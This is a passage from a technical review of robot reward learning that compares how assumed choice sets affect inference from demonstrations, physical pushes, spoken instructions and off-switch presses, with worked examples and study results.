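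Adding an option can rule out more candidates, because the demonstrated path has to beat that option too. A learner that assumes all the real options plus some imaginary ones therefore keeps either the same candidates as a learner that knows the actual set or fewer of them. Jonnavittula and Losey call this learner risk-seeking, meaning it is more confident than it should be. A learner that assumes only some of the real options keeps the same candidates or more, which makes it risk-averse.

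They measure confidence by entropy, but ruling out candidates does not always lower entropy. If a learner starts with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% and rules out the most likely candidate, the other two rise to 50% each, and the learner is less certain than before. The result holds when all candidates start out equally likely.

The worst-case argument does not depend on this. Suppose the learner assumes the person had more options than they did, and one of the imaginary paths is better than the demonstrated one by the person's own standards. The learner then rules out the true reward function. If exactly one other candidate passes the filter, the learner becomes certain of a wrong reward function.

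If the learner assumes too few options, but all of them are real, it never rules out the true reward function. Under that function, the demonstrated path is the best of everything the person could do, so it is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. At worst, the assumed set contains only the demonstrated path, so every candidate reward function fits and the learner learns nothing from the demonstration.

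Learning nothing is still a problem, because the robot has to act on the beliefs it already has. If it considers "upright" and "spill" equally likely, the two rewards cancel out on average, and it plans as if the coffee didn't matter.

### Waiting for people to reveal their options

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot learning from a competent teacher would take far too long to see everything the teacher can do, because people trying to teach a task rarely give the worst demonstrations they can. Collecting demonstrations until it has seen everything is therefore not a practical way for the robot to avoid choosing between these errors.

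Scale the rewards so that the person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. By the Boltzmann rule, the probability of the worst option is $e^0 = 1$ divided by a sum over the whole choice set. That sum is smallest when one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, which gives $e^\beta + |C| - 1$ for a set of $|C|$ options. The probability of seeing the worst option at least once in $N$ demonstrations is therefore at most

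$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{e^\beta + |C| - 1}\right)^N$$

If the person can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and $\beta = 5$, the learner has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations. It would need about 340 demonstrations to raise that chance to 90%. With $\beta = 1$, the chance would be 79% after five demonstrations, so careless teachers reveal their limits much sooner than careful ones.

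### Building alternatives from the demonstration

People don't show the learner the other paths they could have demonstrated, so Jonnavittula and Losey have the learner generate some. It starts with the demonstrated paths and adds variations of each that the same person could probably have produced with less care.

Noisier versions imitate small slips of the joystick. The learner bends the demonstrated path $\xi$ by a random amount $\sigma$, with a matrix $A$ that sets the shape of the bend:

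$$\xi' = \xi + A\sigma$$

Sparser versions imitate a person who makes less effort. Let $U$ be a sequence of joystick inputs, $u^1, u^2, \ldots$, and $g(U)$ the path that the arm follows in response. The learner looks for inputs that stay close to the demonstrated path while pressing the joystick less:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

The number $\lambda$ decides how much closeness to give up for simplicity. Steadier versions imitate a person who holds the joystick in one position instead of constantly adjusting it. The learner finds them in the same way, but penalises changes from one moment to the next:

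$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \lVert u^t - u^{t-1} \rVert^2$$

The learner then treats all these paths as the choice set and applies the Boltzmann rule. In the coffee example, the careless versions tip the cup further than the person did. Since the demonstrated path spills the least of these, the learner infers that the person wants the cup upright. A robot that can coordinate all its joints can then carry the cup level, even though nobody demonstrated that motion.

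This works if people put their effort into what they care about, which is a reasonable assumption for someone struggling with a joystick to keep their coffee from spilling. It would go wrong if the person had demonstrated exactly what they wanted. For example, someone pouring from a cup tilts it on purpose, but still less than a careless version of the same motion would, so the learner might conclude that they want the cup level.

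It can also go wrong if an invented path is beyond the person's abilities. Suppose a person with a tremor wants smooth motion but demonstrates a path with a shakiness of 2. The learner invents a steadier version with a shakiness of 1, which the person could never have produced. If that is the only alternative and $\beta = 1$, the learner becomes 73% confident that the person likes shaking. The noisier versions offer some protection, since adding one with a shakiness of 3 brings that confidence back to 50%.

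McFadden's result on learning from part of a menu does not rescue the method either, because a different demonstration would have produced different alternatives.

### Simulations and a study with ten students

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm on simulated people in four tasks, each with a built-in limitation:

- steering a point to a goal past lava while seeing only a short distance ahead
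- balancing a pole on a cart with slow reactions
- landing a spacecraft with slow reactions
- driving three cars through an obstacle course while controlling only one at a time

The researchers wrote a short list of possible reward functions for each task and varied $\beta$ to simulate more and less careful people. They compared the full algorithm with a learner that knew the actual choice set, one that assumed the person could do anything, and one that used only noisier versions of the demonstration. The learner that assumed the person could do anything was overconfident. The full algorithm and the learner that used only noisier versions, which both invented alternatives to the demonstration, were more cautious than the learner that knew the actual set. The full algorithm used the flawed demonstrations to recover what the simulated people wanted.

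Ten students then taught a real robot arm with seven joints, using a joystick with two axes. In one task, they had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the position of the hand. In another, they had to stack a marker while the researchers added random noise to the arm's motion. The third was the coffee task, with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task.

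The learner now had to estimate continuous weights for the features of each task, rather than work from a short list of reward functions. The researchers compared its estimates with the true weights. They also measured regret against the best possible path under the true reward, a stricter benchmark than Freedman and colleagues used in their grids.

The learner that assumed people could do anything reproduced their flawed demonstrations. Comparing each demonstration only with noisier versions was not enough to reveal what people meant. The full algorithm had the lowest error and regret, and planned paths close to the best one. After seeing what each robot had learned, the students rated the full algorithm higher than either alternative, and one called it "the only one I would trust".

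The study shows that the idea works with real people at the controls, but in all three tasks the students wanted something better than they could show, which suited the algorithm. No task tested whether it overshoots when a demonstration is already right. Jonnavittula and Losey also created the difficulties themselves, so the results may not carry over to people with real physical limitations. They acknowledge that settings such as $\lambda$ need tuning and may depend on the environment.

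Losey's group has kept to this approach. *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) recommends that robots in homes underestimate people's abilities, since users there may lack the skill or patience for perfect demonstrations. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025) treats every kind of input as a choice the person made over other alternatives. The robot's behaviour should be closer to what the person did than to any of those alternatives.

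### Large sets or small ones

Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming a large choice set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small one. Freedman and colleagues' five classes of error help settle the disagreement.

Suppose the person picks the best option they have, and the learner assumes only some of the real options, including that one, and no imaginary ones. Every option in either set is real, so the person's choice is the best across both sets. This case is always class A1, which did almost no harm on average in the grid experiments.

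If the learner assumes all the real options plus some imaginary ones, the error is A2, which was also harmless on average, or the more damaging B2 if an imaginary option is better than the person's choice. The coffee example is a B2 error. The assumed set includes one option worse than the demonstrated one, spilling everything, which is evidence that the person wants the cup upright. But the three better options outweigh that evidence and reverse the learner's belief.

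A small set is therefore safer if every option in it is real. But only the paths the learner has seen are certain to be real. If the set includes even one path that the person could not have taken, and leaves out the real options that were worse, it can produce a B3 error, the class with the highest regret in the grids. This happens in the example of the person with a tremor.

The options in the choice set that are better than the demonstration matter more than the size of the set. A learner should include such an option only if there is good reason to think the person could have chosen it. But the learner can't tell which options are better until it has learned the reward. Jonnavittula and Losey's careless versions of the demonstration are guesses at paths the person could have taken but would consider worse.

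How good that guess needs to be depends on the gap between what the robot can do and what the person can show it. Someone steering a seven-jointed arm with a joystick can't produce most of the motions the arm can make, so assuming that they considered all of them risks B2 errors. Someone drawing a route on a map can draw almost any route, so a learner that ignored most of the possible routes would lose information from the drawing.

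A learner can also stay uncertain about the choice set, as in the maze study by Rane and colleagues. In the coffee example, suppose the learner starts by giving equal probability to the two choice sets in the table. After one demonstration, it assigns 65% probability to the person wanting the cup upright, and 82% to the choice set that contains only spilling most of the coffee and spilling all of it. This avoids the reversal, but only because the correct choice set was one of the two the learner considered.

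### When fewer options make a learner too sure

The papers' results on confidence also conflict. In the grids, learners that assumed too few options were usually overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse for people who never make mistakes. If the learner allows for mistakes, either can happen.

A made-up example with $\beta = 1$ shows this. The learner considers two equally likely reward functions, the true one and a rival. The person demonstrates a path and could have taken either of two others.

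| Path | Reward under the true function | Reward under the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative X | −0.1 | +1 |
| Alternative Y | −0.1 | −3 |

If the learner assumes that X was the only alternative, the person's choice has a probability of 52% under the true function and 27% under the rival. The learner's belief in the true function rises to $0.52/(0.52 + 0.27)$, or 66%. If the learner also counts Y as an alternative, the probability under the true function drops to 36%, because that function rates Y almost as highly as the demonstrated path. The probability under the rival stays at 27%, because the rival rates Y very low. The learner's belief in the true function therefore falls to 57%.

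| Alternatives that the learner assumes | Belief in the true function |
|---|---|
| X and Y (correct) | 57% |
| Only X | 66% |
| Only Y | 36% |
| None | 50% |

A learner that leaves out Y is overconfident, as in the grid experiments. If it leaves out both alternatives, it is underconfident, as Jonnavittula and Losey predict. If it leaves out only X, it favours the rival function, even though every option it assumes is real. Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee that a learner who assumes too few options will at worst learn nothing therefore fails when the learner allows for mistakes. The problem shrinks as $\beta$ grows. When the learner assumes Y as the only alternative, its belief in the true function is 42% at $\beta = 10$ and almost exactly 50% at $\beta = 50$.

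Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations included people who made mistakes, and small choice sets still made the learner cautious, probably because the alternatives in them were close to the demonstration. A near-copy earns almost the same reward under every candidate reward function, so including it lowers the demonstration's probability under each one by a similar factor and hardly changes the learner's belief. Freedman and colleagues drew their paths at random from very different routes, so a single missing path could matter a great deal.

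Extra paths in the grids probably shifted the belief in different directions, but in the coffee example all three imaginary paths suggest that the person likes spilling, so the learner becomes more certain of this.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

More recent methods choose their alternatives differently. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* criticises a later method by Mehta and Losey for comparing demonstrations only with nearby paths. A good demonstration is better than most things a robot could do, and a learner that compares it only with close variants does not learn this.

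The paper's own algorithm, LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations), uses the robot's attempts as alternatives. The robot begins with random actions. The learner fits a reward function that ranks every demonstration above everything the robot has done so far, and the robot trains on that function. Its new attempts then join the alternatives, and the cycle repeats. The Boltzmann rule compares each demonstration with the robot's attempts and any demonstrations the person ranked lower. The learner doesn't have to generate hypothetical paths, and the alternatives get harder to beat as the robot improves. People can also supply failed demonstrations, which the learner ranks below the robot's attempts.

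The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with 16 runs each. The table gives its average final score, measured by the true reward, next to the best result from two established methods. Higher scores are better.

| Task | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | Best other method | LEOPARD, demonstrations and comparisons | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running on two legs) | 5,020 | 1,790 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
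| Ant (walking on four legs) | 3,000 | 1,780 | 2,630 | 150 |
| Lunar Lander | −34 | −100 | −140 | −684 |
| Cliff Walking | 580 | 849 | 670 | 1 |

LEOPARD did clearly better in most of these comparisons. With demonstrations only, it scored lower on Cliff Walking, where the robot has to reach a goal without stepping off an edge. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but the researchers had excluded runs with extremely low scores, including three of LEOPARD's 16 and none of the other methods'. When failed demonstrations replaced some of the successful ones, LEOPARD's score rose to 883 on Cliff Walking but fell on the other three tasks, including a drop from 3,000 to 754 on Ant.

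The demonstrations came from software trained on the true reward, so they were usually better than the robot's attempts, but demonstrations from a person with a joystick may not be. LEOPARD ranks demonstrations above both the robot's past and future behaviour. If the robot carried the cup more steadily than the person had, the learner would treat the steadier path as an alternative the person had rejected, and the coffee problem would return.

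### Declaring how far people fall short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people choose. Instead, someone declares a limit $\epsilon$ on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator stays within that limit:

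$$\max_{d'} \; r \cdot d' - r \cdot d \le \epsilon$$

Here $d$ records how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and $d'$ ranges over everything the robot could do. With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

In the coffee example, the person who spills 75% falls short by 0.75 if they want the cup upright and by 0.25 if they want to spill. With a limit of 0.8, the learner keeps both explanations. Suppose a second person, who wants the same thing, spills 10% and has a limit of 0.2. If this person wanted to spill, they would fall short by 0.9, so the learner rules that explanation out.

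Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can come close to the right set of reward functions even if no demonstrator is nearly perfect. The proof requires that, for every badly wrong reward function, some demonstrator has a limit tight enough to rule it out. They also construct cases in which two standard approaches, a Boltzmann-style model and a method based on ranking demonstrators, stay wrong by a fixed amount while their own method comes arbitrarily close.

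These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are correct. If somebody set a limit of 0.5 for the person who spills 75%, the learner would rule out the possibility that the person wants the cup upright and keep the possibility that they want to spill. The designer no longer has to list the person's options but must still judge how far the person's abilities fall short of the robot's.

### Nearby actions as what the person meant

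Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, also consider actions close to the demonstrated ones, but treat them as actions the person may have meant to take, whereas the coffee algorithm treats nearby paths as ones the person could have taken but rejected. This resembles a change to the grounding function in the 2020 formalism, because each demonstrated action now stands for a neighbourhood of actions.

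The method imitates people directly and does not infer a reward function. For each demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$, it collects the actions within a distance $\Delta$, written $N(s, a)$ here, and trains the robot to minimise

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \; \sum_{a' \in N(s,a)} \hat{\pi}(a' \mid s) \, \ln \pi(a' \mid s)$$

The function $\pi$ gives the probability that the robot takes each action, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the same function rescaled to add up to one within the neighbourhood. The total is lowest when the robot confidently picks a single action inside each neighbourhood. A neural network tends to respond similarly to similar states, so it learns a simple pattern of actions that fall inside all the neighbourhoods. The robot copies the person exactly when $\Delta = 0$ and can ignore them when $\Delta$ is very large.

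Twenty people provided demonstrations for three simulated tasks, and demonstrations for a fourth came from an existing data set. The new method outperformed the best of four other imitation methods by 8% at steering a car through an intersection, 38% at balancing a pole, 276% at driving around a race track and 11% at moving a can with a robot arm.

The same 20 people then used a joystick to teach a real arm to play air hockey, and sometimes missed the puck. Sagheb and Losey trained each method 50 times on between 10 and 160 seconds of this play. With the new method, the arm hit the puck significantly more often than with three other methods and took less time per hit. It did not travel a significantly shorter distance per hit than with one of those methods, but with that method the arm mostly stayed near its starting position and missed the puck.

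The designer has to choose $\Delta$, and if it is much larger than people's real errors, the robot can do worse than one that simply copies people. The method also works poorly when there are several good ways to do a task. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will probably learn only one of the two routes.

It also assumes that the demonstrations, taken together, show a pattern despite the mistakes in them. That suits air hockey, where people miss the puck in different ways. But the person with the coffee cup makes the same mistake every time, so the simplest pattern in their demonstrations is a tilted cup.

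## Pushing a robot or telling it what to avoid

People who can't demonstrate how to carry a cup level can often still correct a robot that carries it badly, by pushing its arm or telling it what to avoid. To learn from these corrections, the robot has to guess what else the person could have done, as it does with a demonstration, but it also has to work out which trajectory each possible push or sentence stands for.

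### From a push to a path

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup 40 cm above a table when someone presses the arm down by 20 cm and lets go. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person chose this push from all the displacements they could have applied at that moment. The grounding function maps a displacement $\Delta q$ to the path that stays closest to the planned path $\xi_R$ while passing through the new position:

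$$\psi(\Delta q) = \arg\min_{\xi} \lVert \xi - \xi_R \rVert_A^2$$

The candidates $\xi$ are the paths with the original start and end that have the arm in its new position at the moment of the push.

The matrix $A$ determines which paths count as close to each other. For example, a path might be described by five points, each 40 cm high, and the person might push the middle one down to 20 cm. If closeness means the ordinary distance between corresponding points, only the middle point moves, and the heights become 40, 40, 20, 40 and 40 cm. The cup would drop suddenly and jump back up. If $A$ instead penalises differences in how far neighbouring points move, the change spreads along the path, and the heights become 40, 30, 20, 30 and 40 cm.

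Even the smoother path is only a guess at what the person meant. Someone who worries that the cup will break if it falls may want the robot to keep it low all the way across. The learner therefore treats the bent path as evidence about the reward and plans a new path from the reward it infers.

### Better than what?

Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's correction is the best one they could have given, while other methods assume only that it improved on the original path.

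Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare the correction with the original and with random variations on the correction, much as the coffee algorithm generated alternatives around a demonstration. They train a neural network $R$ to minimise

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(\xi_c) - R(\xi_r)\big) - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(R(\xi_c) - R(\hat{\xi}_c)\big)\right]$$

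where $\xi_c$ is the corrected stretch of the path, $\xi_r$ the stretch it replaced, and $\hat{\xi}_c$ a random variation on $\xi_c$.

A made-up example shows how much the assumption matters. The learner considers two equally likely explanations for the push from 40 to 20 cm: the person wants the cup as low as possible, or wants it at exactly 20 cm. The reward falls by 1 for each 10 cm of height under the first explanation, and by 1 for each 10 cm away from 20 cm under the second. If $\beta = 1$ and we treat Mehta and Losey's loss as a negative log probability, the learner's beliefs are as follows.

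| Heights that the learner compares with 20 cm | Belief that the person wants exactly 20 cm |
|---|---|
| All the other possible pushes: 10, 30 and 40 cm (no push) | 69% |
| Only the original 40 cm | 50% |
| The original 40 cm, and variations at 15 and 25 cm | 56% |

Both explanations fit the person's preference for 20 cm over 40 cm equally well. Only the options below 20 cm can distinguish them, because someone who wanted the cup as low as possible would have kept pushing.

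But the person may have been unable to push further. These arms typically resist more the further they move from their planned path. If 20 cm was as low as the person could press the arm, the learners in the first and third rows wrongly include lower heights among the person's options and move towards the wrong explanation. This is the same B2 error as in the coffee example. The learner in the second row avoids this error, but when a person could have pushed lower and chose not to, it learns nothing from where they stopped.

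### Teaching a real arm by pushing it

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, allow for this resistance by assuming that people dislike effort. A person with reward weights $\theta$ chooses a push that improves the path without requiring too much force. Calculating the probability of a push would mean integrating over every path the person could have wanted, which takes too long while the arm is moving. The researchers approximate the integral around the robot's planned path, and the update simplifies to

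$$\hat{\theta}' = \hat{\theta} + \alpha \left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the current estimate of the weights, $\xi_H$ the bent path, $\Phi$ the total of each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ the learning step size. If the bent path keeps the cup further from a laptop, the weight on distance from the laptop rises. The model starts with all possible pushes, but the formula the robot runs compares the bent path only with the original.

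In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the shortcut with a slower method that keeps a probability for each of two candidate objectives. They used a simulation simple enough for the slower method. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 with the shortcut and 0.55 with the slower method.

In Bajcsy and colleagues' study, ten people with technical backgrounds worked next to a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. The researchers showed each participant the desired path and asked them to correct the robot with as little pushing as possible. One version of the robot learned from the pushes. The other gave way when pushed and then returned to its original path, the most common way for robots to respond to contact.

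With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. They also rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| Rating | Learning robot | Robot that returned to its path |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Required little effort | 5.1 | 1.25 |
| Worked with the person | 4.8 | 1.8 |
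| Was predictable | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant said after a hard enough push, the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do the task correctly.

The study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but it doesn't test which alternatives the learner should assume. It also made pushes easy to interpret, because each task had only one unknown weight and the learner could not mistake a push about height for one about tilt.

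### Pushes that change more than people intend

When several weights are unknown, that mistake becomes likely, because it is hard to move one part of a jointed arm without moving another. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may also tilt it. The update above then changes both weights, as if the person had wanted the tilt. This amounts to assuming a choice set in which the person could have lowered the cup without tilting it.

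Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), which Losey and colleagues describe in detail. The learner updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. If a push changes the height feature by 0.3 and the tilt feature by 0.1, the learner adjusts the height weight by $0.3\alpha$ and leaves the tilt weight alone. This amounts to using a different grounding function, because the push now stands for a path that differs from the original in only one feature.

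Losey and colleagues first simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body when they meant to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the robot behaved identically with both methods.

Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm, knowing which one they were using. When the cup's height and angle both started out wrong, the one-at-a-time robot learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it did better at keeping the angle correct but ended up significantly further from the correct height. This robot learns nothing about height from a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

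In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt less need to undo things it had learned by mistake. However, they did not use significantly less time or force to correct it.

A person can also make a single correction with several pushes, for example by lowering the arm in stages. Earlier methods compared each push with the robot's previous behaviour and ignored the connections between pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that learns from the whole sequence.

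### Pushes that no reward explains

A person may also push for a reason the learner cannot represent. Suppose someone pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, but the learner's only feature is distance to the table. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a standard learner interpreted such pushes as preferences about height. It kept changing its estimate, and the arm moved up and down.

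The paper's method for spotting poorly explained demonstrations, which estimates $\beta$ along with the reward, is too slow to run in full during a push. For pushes, the researchers use a test of efficiency. The learner finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push $u$, and estimates

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda \left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

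where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ is how much they dislike effort.

Suppose height is the only known feature, and a person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. A force of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so the difference in the denominator is $25 - 9 = 16$. If the sideways force had been 1, the difference would have been $10 - 9 = 1$, and $\hat{\beta}$ would have been 16 times as large. The sideways force doesn't help lower the arm, which suggests that the person wanted something other than a change in height.

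The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and used them to convert $\hat{\beta}$ into a probability that the robot's features can explain a push. The learner shrinks its update when that probability is low. In the mug example, the learner hardly changed its estimate and the arm moved smoothly, but the robot still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

The test is more likely to miss a preference that the learner's candidate rewards leave out when there are many candidates. A large set will usually contain one that explains any single push fairly well, so the learner may mistake the missing preference for human error. The learner needs many varied pushes to tell that no candidate explains them all.

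### A missing feature or a missing option

$\hat{\beta}$ can also be low because the person could not make a more efficient push, which the efficiency test doesn't account for. Suppose the person who pushed down and sideways cared only about height, but was sitting beside the arm and could not reach over it to press straight down. Their push was the most efficient one available to them, so a learner that compared it only with pushes they could have made would find no wasted force and trust it completely. But a learner that assumes every push was possible compares it with pressing straight down, and so dismisses good evidence about height.

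Someone who wants the cup lower and also further from a laptop might make the same push. In that case the choice set is right, and the reward function lacks a feature. The learner measures the same force and calculates the same $\hat{\beta}$ in both cases, but they need different fixes. Adding a laptop feature would teach the robot a preference that the person beside the arm doesn't have, while removing straight-down pushes from the choice set would keep the robot from learning that the other person wants the cup further from the laptop.

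We could tell them apart by having the person push from the other side of the table. If the sideways force reverses, it probably came from where they were sitting. If it still points away from the laptop, they probably care about the laptop.

Mehta and Losey's neural network learns the reward directly from the robot's state, which includes the positions of objects, rather than from a fixed list of features. They report that it learned new or unexpected tasks more accurately than methods that rely on known features. This deals with some missing features, but not with missing options. The network will also still learn the wrong reward if it compares a correction with variations the person could not have produced.

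### Robots that ask

A robot can also ask the person what they meant. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, do this for features that the robot knows about but that people taught poorly. Their system starts from demonstrations and gives each feature $i$ its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i \, \theta_i \, \phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

$\theta_i$ is zero if people don't care about the distance to a laptop, and $\beta_i$ is zero if they care but were too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The product $\beta_i\theta_i$ is zero either way, so no number of such demonstrations can distinguish the two cases.

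A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, and the system then looks for remaining features that vary widely between demonstrations. It names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. If the distance to the laptop still varies when people are thinking about it, they probably don't care about that distance.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. When the robot had named the feature, new demonstrations improved its choices by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best paths. They made its choices worse by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These effects are small. The researchers had also told the robot which feature to name, so the study doesn't test whether it would have found the right one.

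*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a second system, in which the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features and discards its conclusions about poorly taught ones. To relearn those, it shows people two paths that differ in the uncertain feature and asks which is better. This replaces an implicit choice set with an explicit one. In simulations, the method gave 13% more reward than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten.

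In a study with another twelve people, the corrected starting belief and naming the feature each led to better rewards, and they worked best together. But when naming the feature leads people to attend only to the laptop, they don't reveal how much distance from it they would give up for a steadier cup. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance with these instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined.

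Both systems choose their questions from a list of known features, so neither would ask about cup angle if it weren't on the list. A robot could combine these systems with the efficiency test and ask an open question when no feature on its list explains a push.

### Do not go into the water

Language can express preferences that are hard to convey by pushing the robot, but a sentence rarely describes a single trajectory. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so.

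Suppose the robot can stay where it is, take a dry path or take a wet path. The person can say "avoid the water", which fits staying and the dry path equally well, or "stay put", which fits only staying. The trajectory the person wants has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 4$.

For someone who wants the dry path, "avoid the water" is worth 0.5 on average, because half of the trajectories that fit it are the right one, and "stay put" is worth 0. They say "avoid the water" with probability

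$$\frac{e^{4 \times 0.5}}{e^{4 \times 0.5} + e^{0}} = 88\%$$

For someone who wants the robot to stay, "avoid the water" is still worth 0.5, but "stay put" is worth 1, so they say "avoid the water" only 12% of the time. If the learner considered both wishes equally likely beforehand, hearing "avoid the water" makes it 88% confident that the person wants the dry path. If "stay put" was never available, both people would have said "avoid the water" every time, so hearing it should leave the learner at 50%.

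Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. A listener infers more than the literal meaning by considering what else the speaker could have said. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which systems that interpreted instructions pragmatically outperformed systems that took them literally.

### A comparison with rational speech acts

Jeon and colleagues claim that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning that they take from work by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller. That model also has a listener who reasons about a speaker choosing among sentences. In its usual form, without a cost for longer sentences, a speaker who has trajectory $\xi$ in mind chooses sentence $u$ with probability

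$$P(u \mid \xi) \propto L_0(\xi \mid u)^{\alpha} = e^{\alpha \ln L_0(\xi \mid u)}$$

where $L_0(\xi \mid u)$ is the probability that a literal-minded listener would pick $\xi$ after hearing $u$, and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. In the water example, the average reward of a sentence is exactly $L_0(\xi \mid u)$, so Jeon and colleagues' rule becomes $P(u \mid \xi) \propto e^{\beta L_0(\xi \mid u)}$. The logarithm is missing, and the numbers differ.

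| With $\alpha = \beta = 4$ | Reward-rational choice | Rational speech acts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants the dry path says "avoid the water" | 88% | 100% |
| Someone who wants the robot to stay says "avoid the water" | 12% | 6% |
| Belief in the dry path after "avoid the water" | 88% | 94% |

Raising $\beta$ to about 5.7 would make the last row agree but not the first. Under rational speech acts, a speaker never says something that rules out what they want, because the listener would then give it zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the Boltzmann rule, the low reward only makes such a statement less likely. The two models have the same structure, but they are equivalent only if the speaker in rational speech acts maximises average reward instead of the logarithm of the probability of being understood.

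### The sentences nobody said

Both models depend heavily on which other sentences the learner includes. Suppose the person could also have said "take the dry path". Someone who wants the dry path now has a better sentence than "avoid the water", just as someone who wants the robot to stay has "stay put". Each says "avoid the water" 12% of the time, and the learner's belief in the dry path falls from 88% back to 50%. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. The learner can infer that the robot should move only if "stay put" comes to mind more readily than the equally specific "take the dry path".

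If the learner leaves out sentences that people could say, hearing "avoid the water" may not even lower its belief that the person wants the robot to get wet. So far the learner has ignored that possibility. If it considers all three wishes equally likely and assumes that people can say only "avoid the water" or "stay put", its belief that the person wants the wet path is 33% both before and after it hears "avoid the water". Neither sentence helps someone who wants the robot in the water, so the Boltzmann rule predicts that they would choose between the two at random. If the learner assumes that people can also say "go into the water", hearing "avoid the water" lowers that belief to 2%.

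The opposite error is likely with a voice-controlled robot that accepts only a few fixed commands. Suppose "avoid the water" is one of them and "stay put" is not, but the learner was built to interpret ordinary speech. Someone who wants the robot to stay still can only say "avoid the water". The learner's model includes "stay put" as an option, so it assigns an 88% probability to the person wanting the robot to move. If the person repeats the command when the robot sets off, and the learner counts the repetition as independent evidence, that probability rises to 98%.

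## Switching a robot off, or leaving it on

An off switch offers even fewer options than a handful of voice commands, because the person can only press it or leave it alone. Jeon and colleagues found no earlier work that spelled out how to learn a reward from this choice, so they derived a rule from their formalism. Write $\xi_R$ for the full plan, which the robot finishes if nobody intervenes, and $\xi_{\text{off}}$ for the plan up to the press followed by standing still. The probability of a press is

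$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{off}})}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{off}})} + e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}}$$

If someone switches a robot off just before it knocks over a vase, the robot can learn to avoid similar plans. But pressing the off switch once gives the robot only one comparison, between two paths that are identical up to the moment of the press. This helps explain why stopping the robot was the least informative of the four kinds of feedback that Larian and colleagues compared.

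### Three models of the same press

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, let the person choose when to stop the robot as well as whether to. The person sees the whole plan in advance and picks a stopping point $t$:

$$P(t \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_{0:t})}}{\sum_{k=0}^{T} e^{\beta r(\xi_{0:k})}}$$

Here $\xi_{0:k}$ is the planned path up to step $k$, and $T$ is the last step, so letting the robot finish is one of the options. Nothing that happens after the stop counts towards the reward. A stop at step 7 is evidence that stopping at step 6 or step 8 would have been worse.

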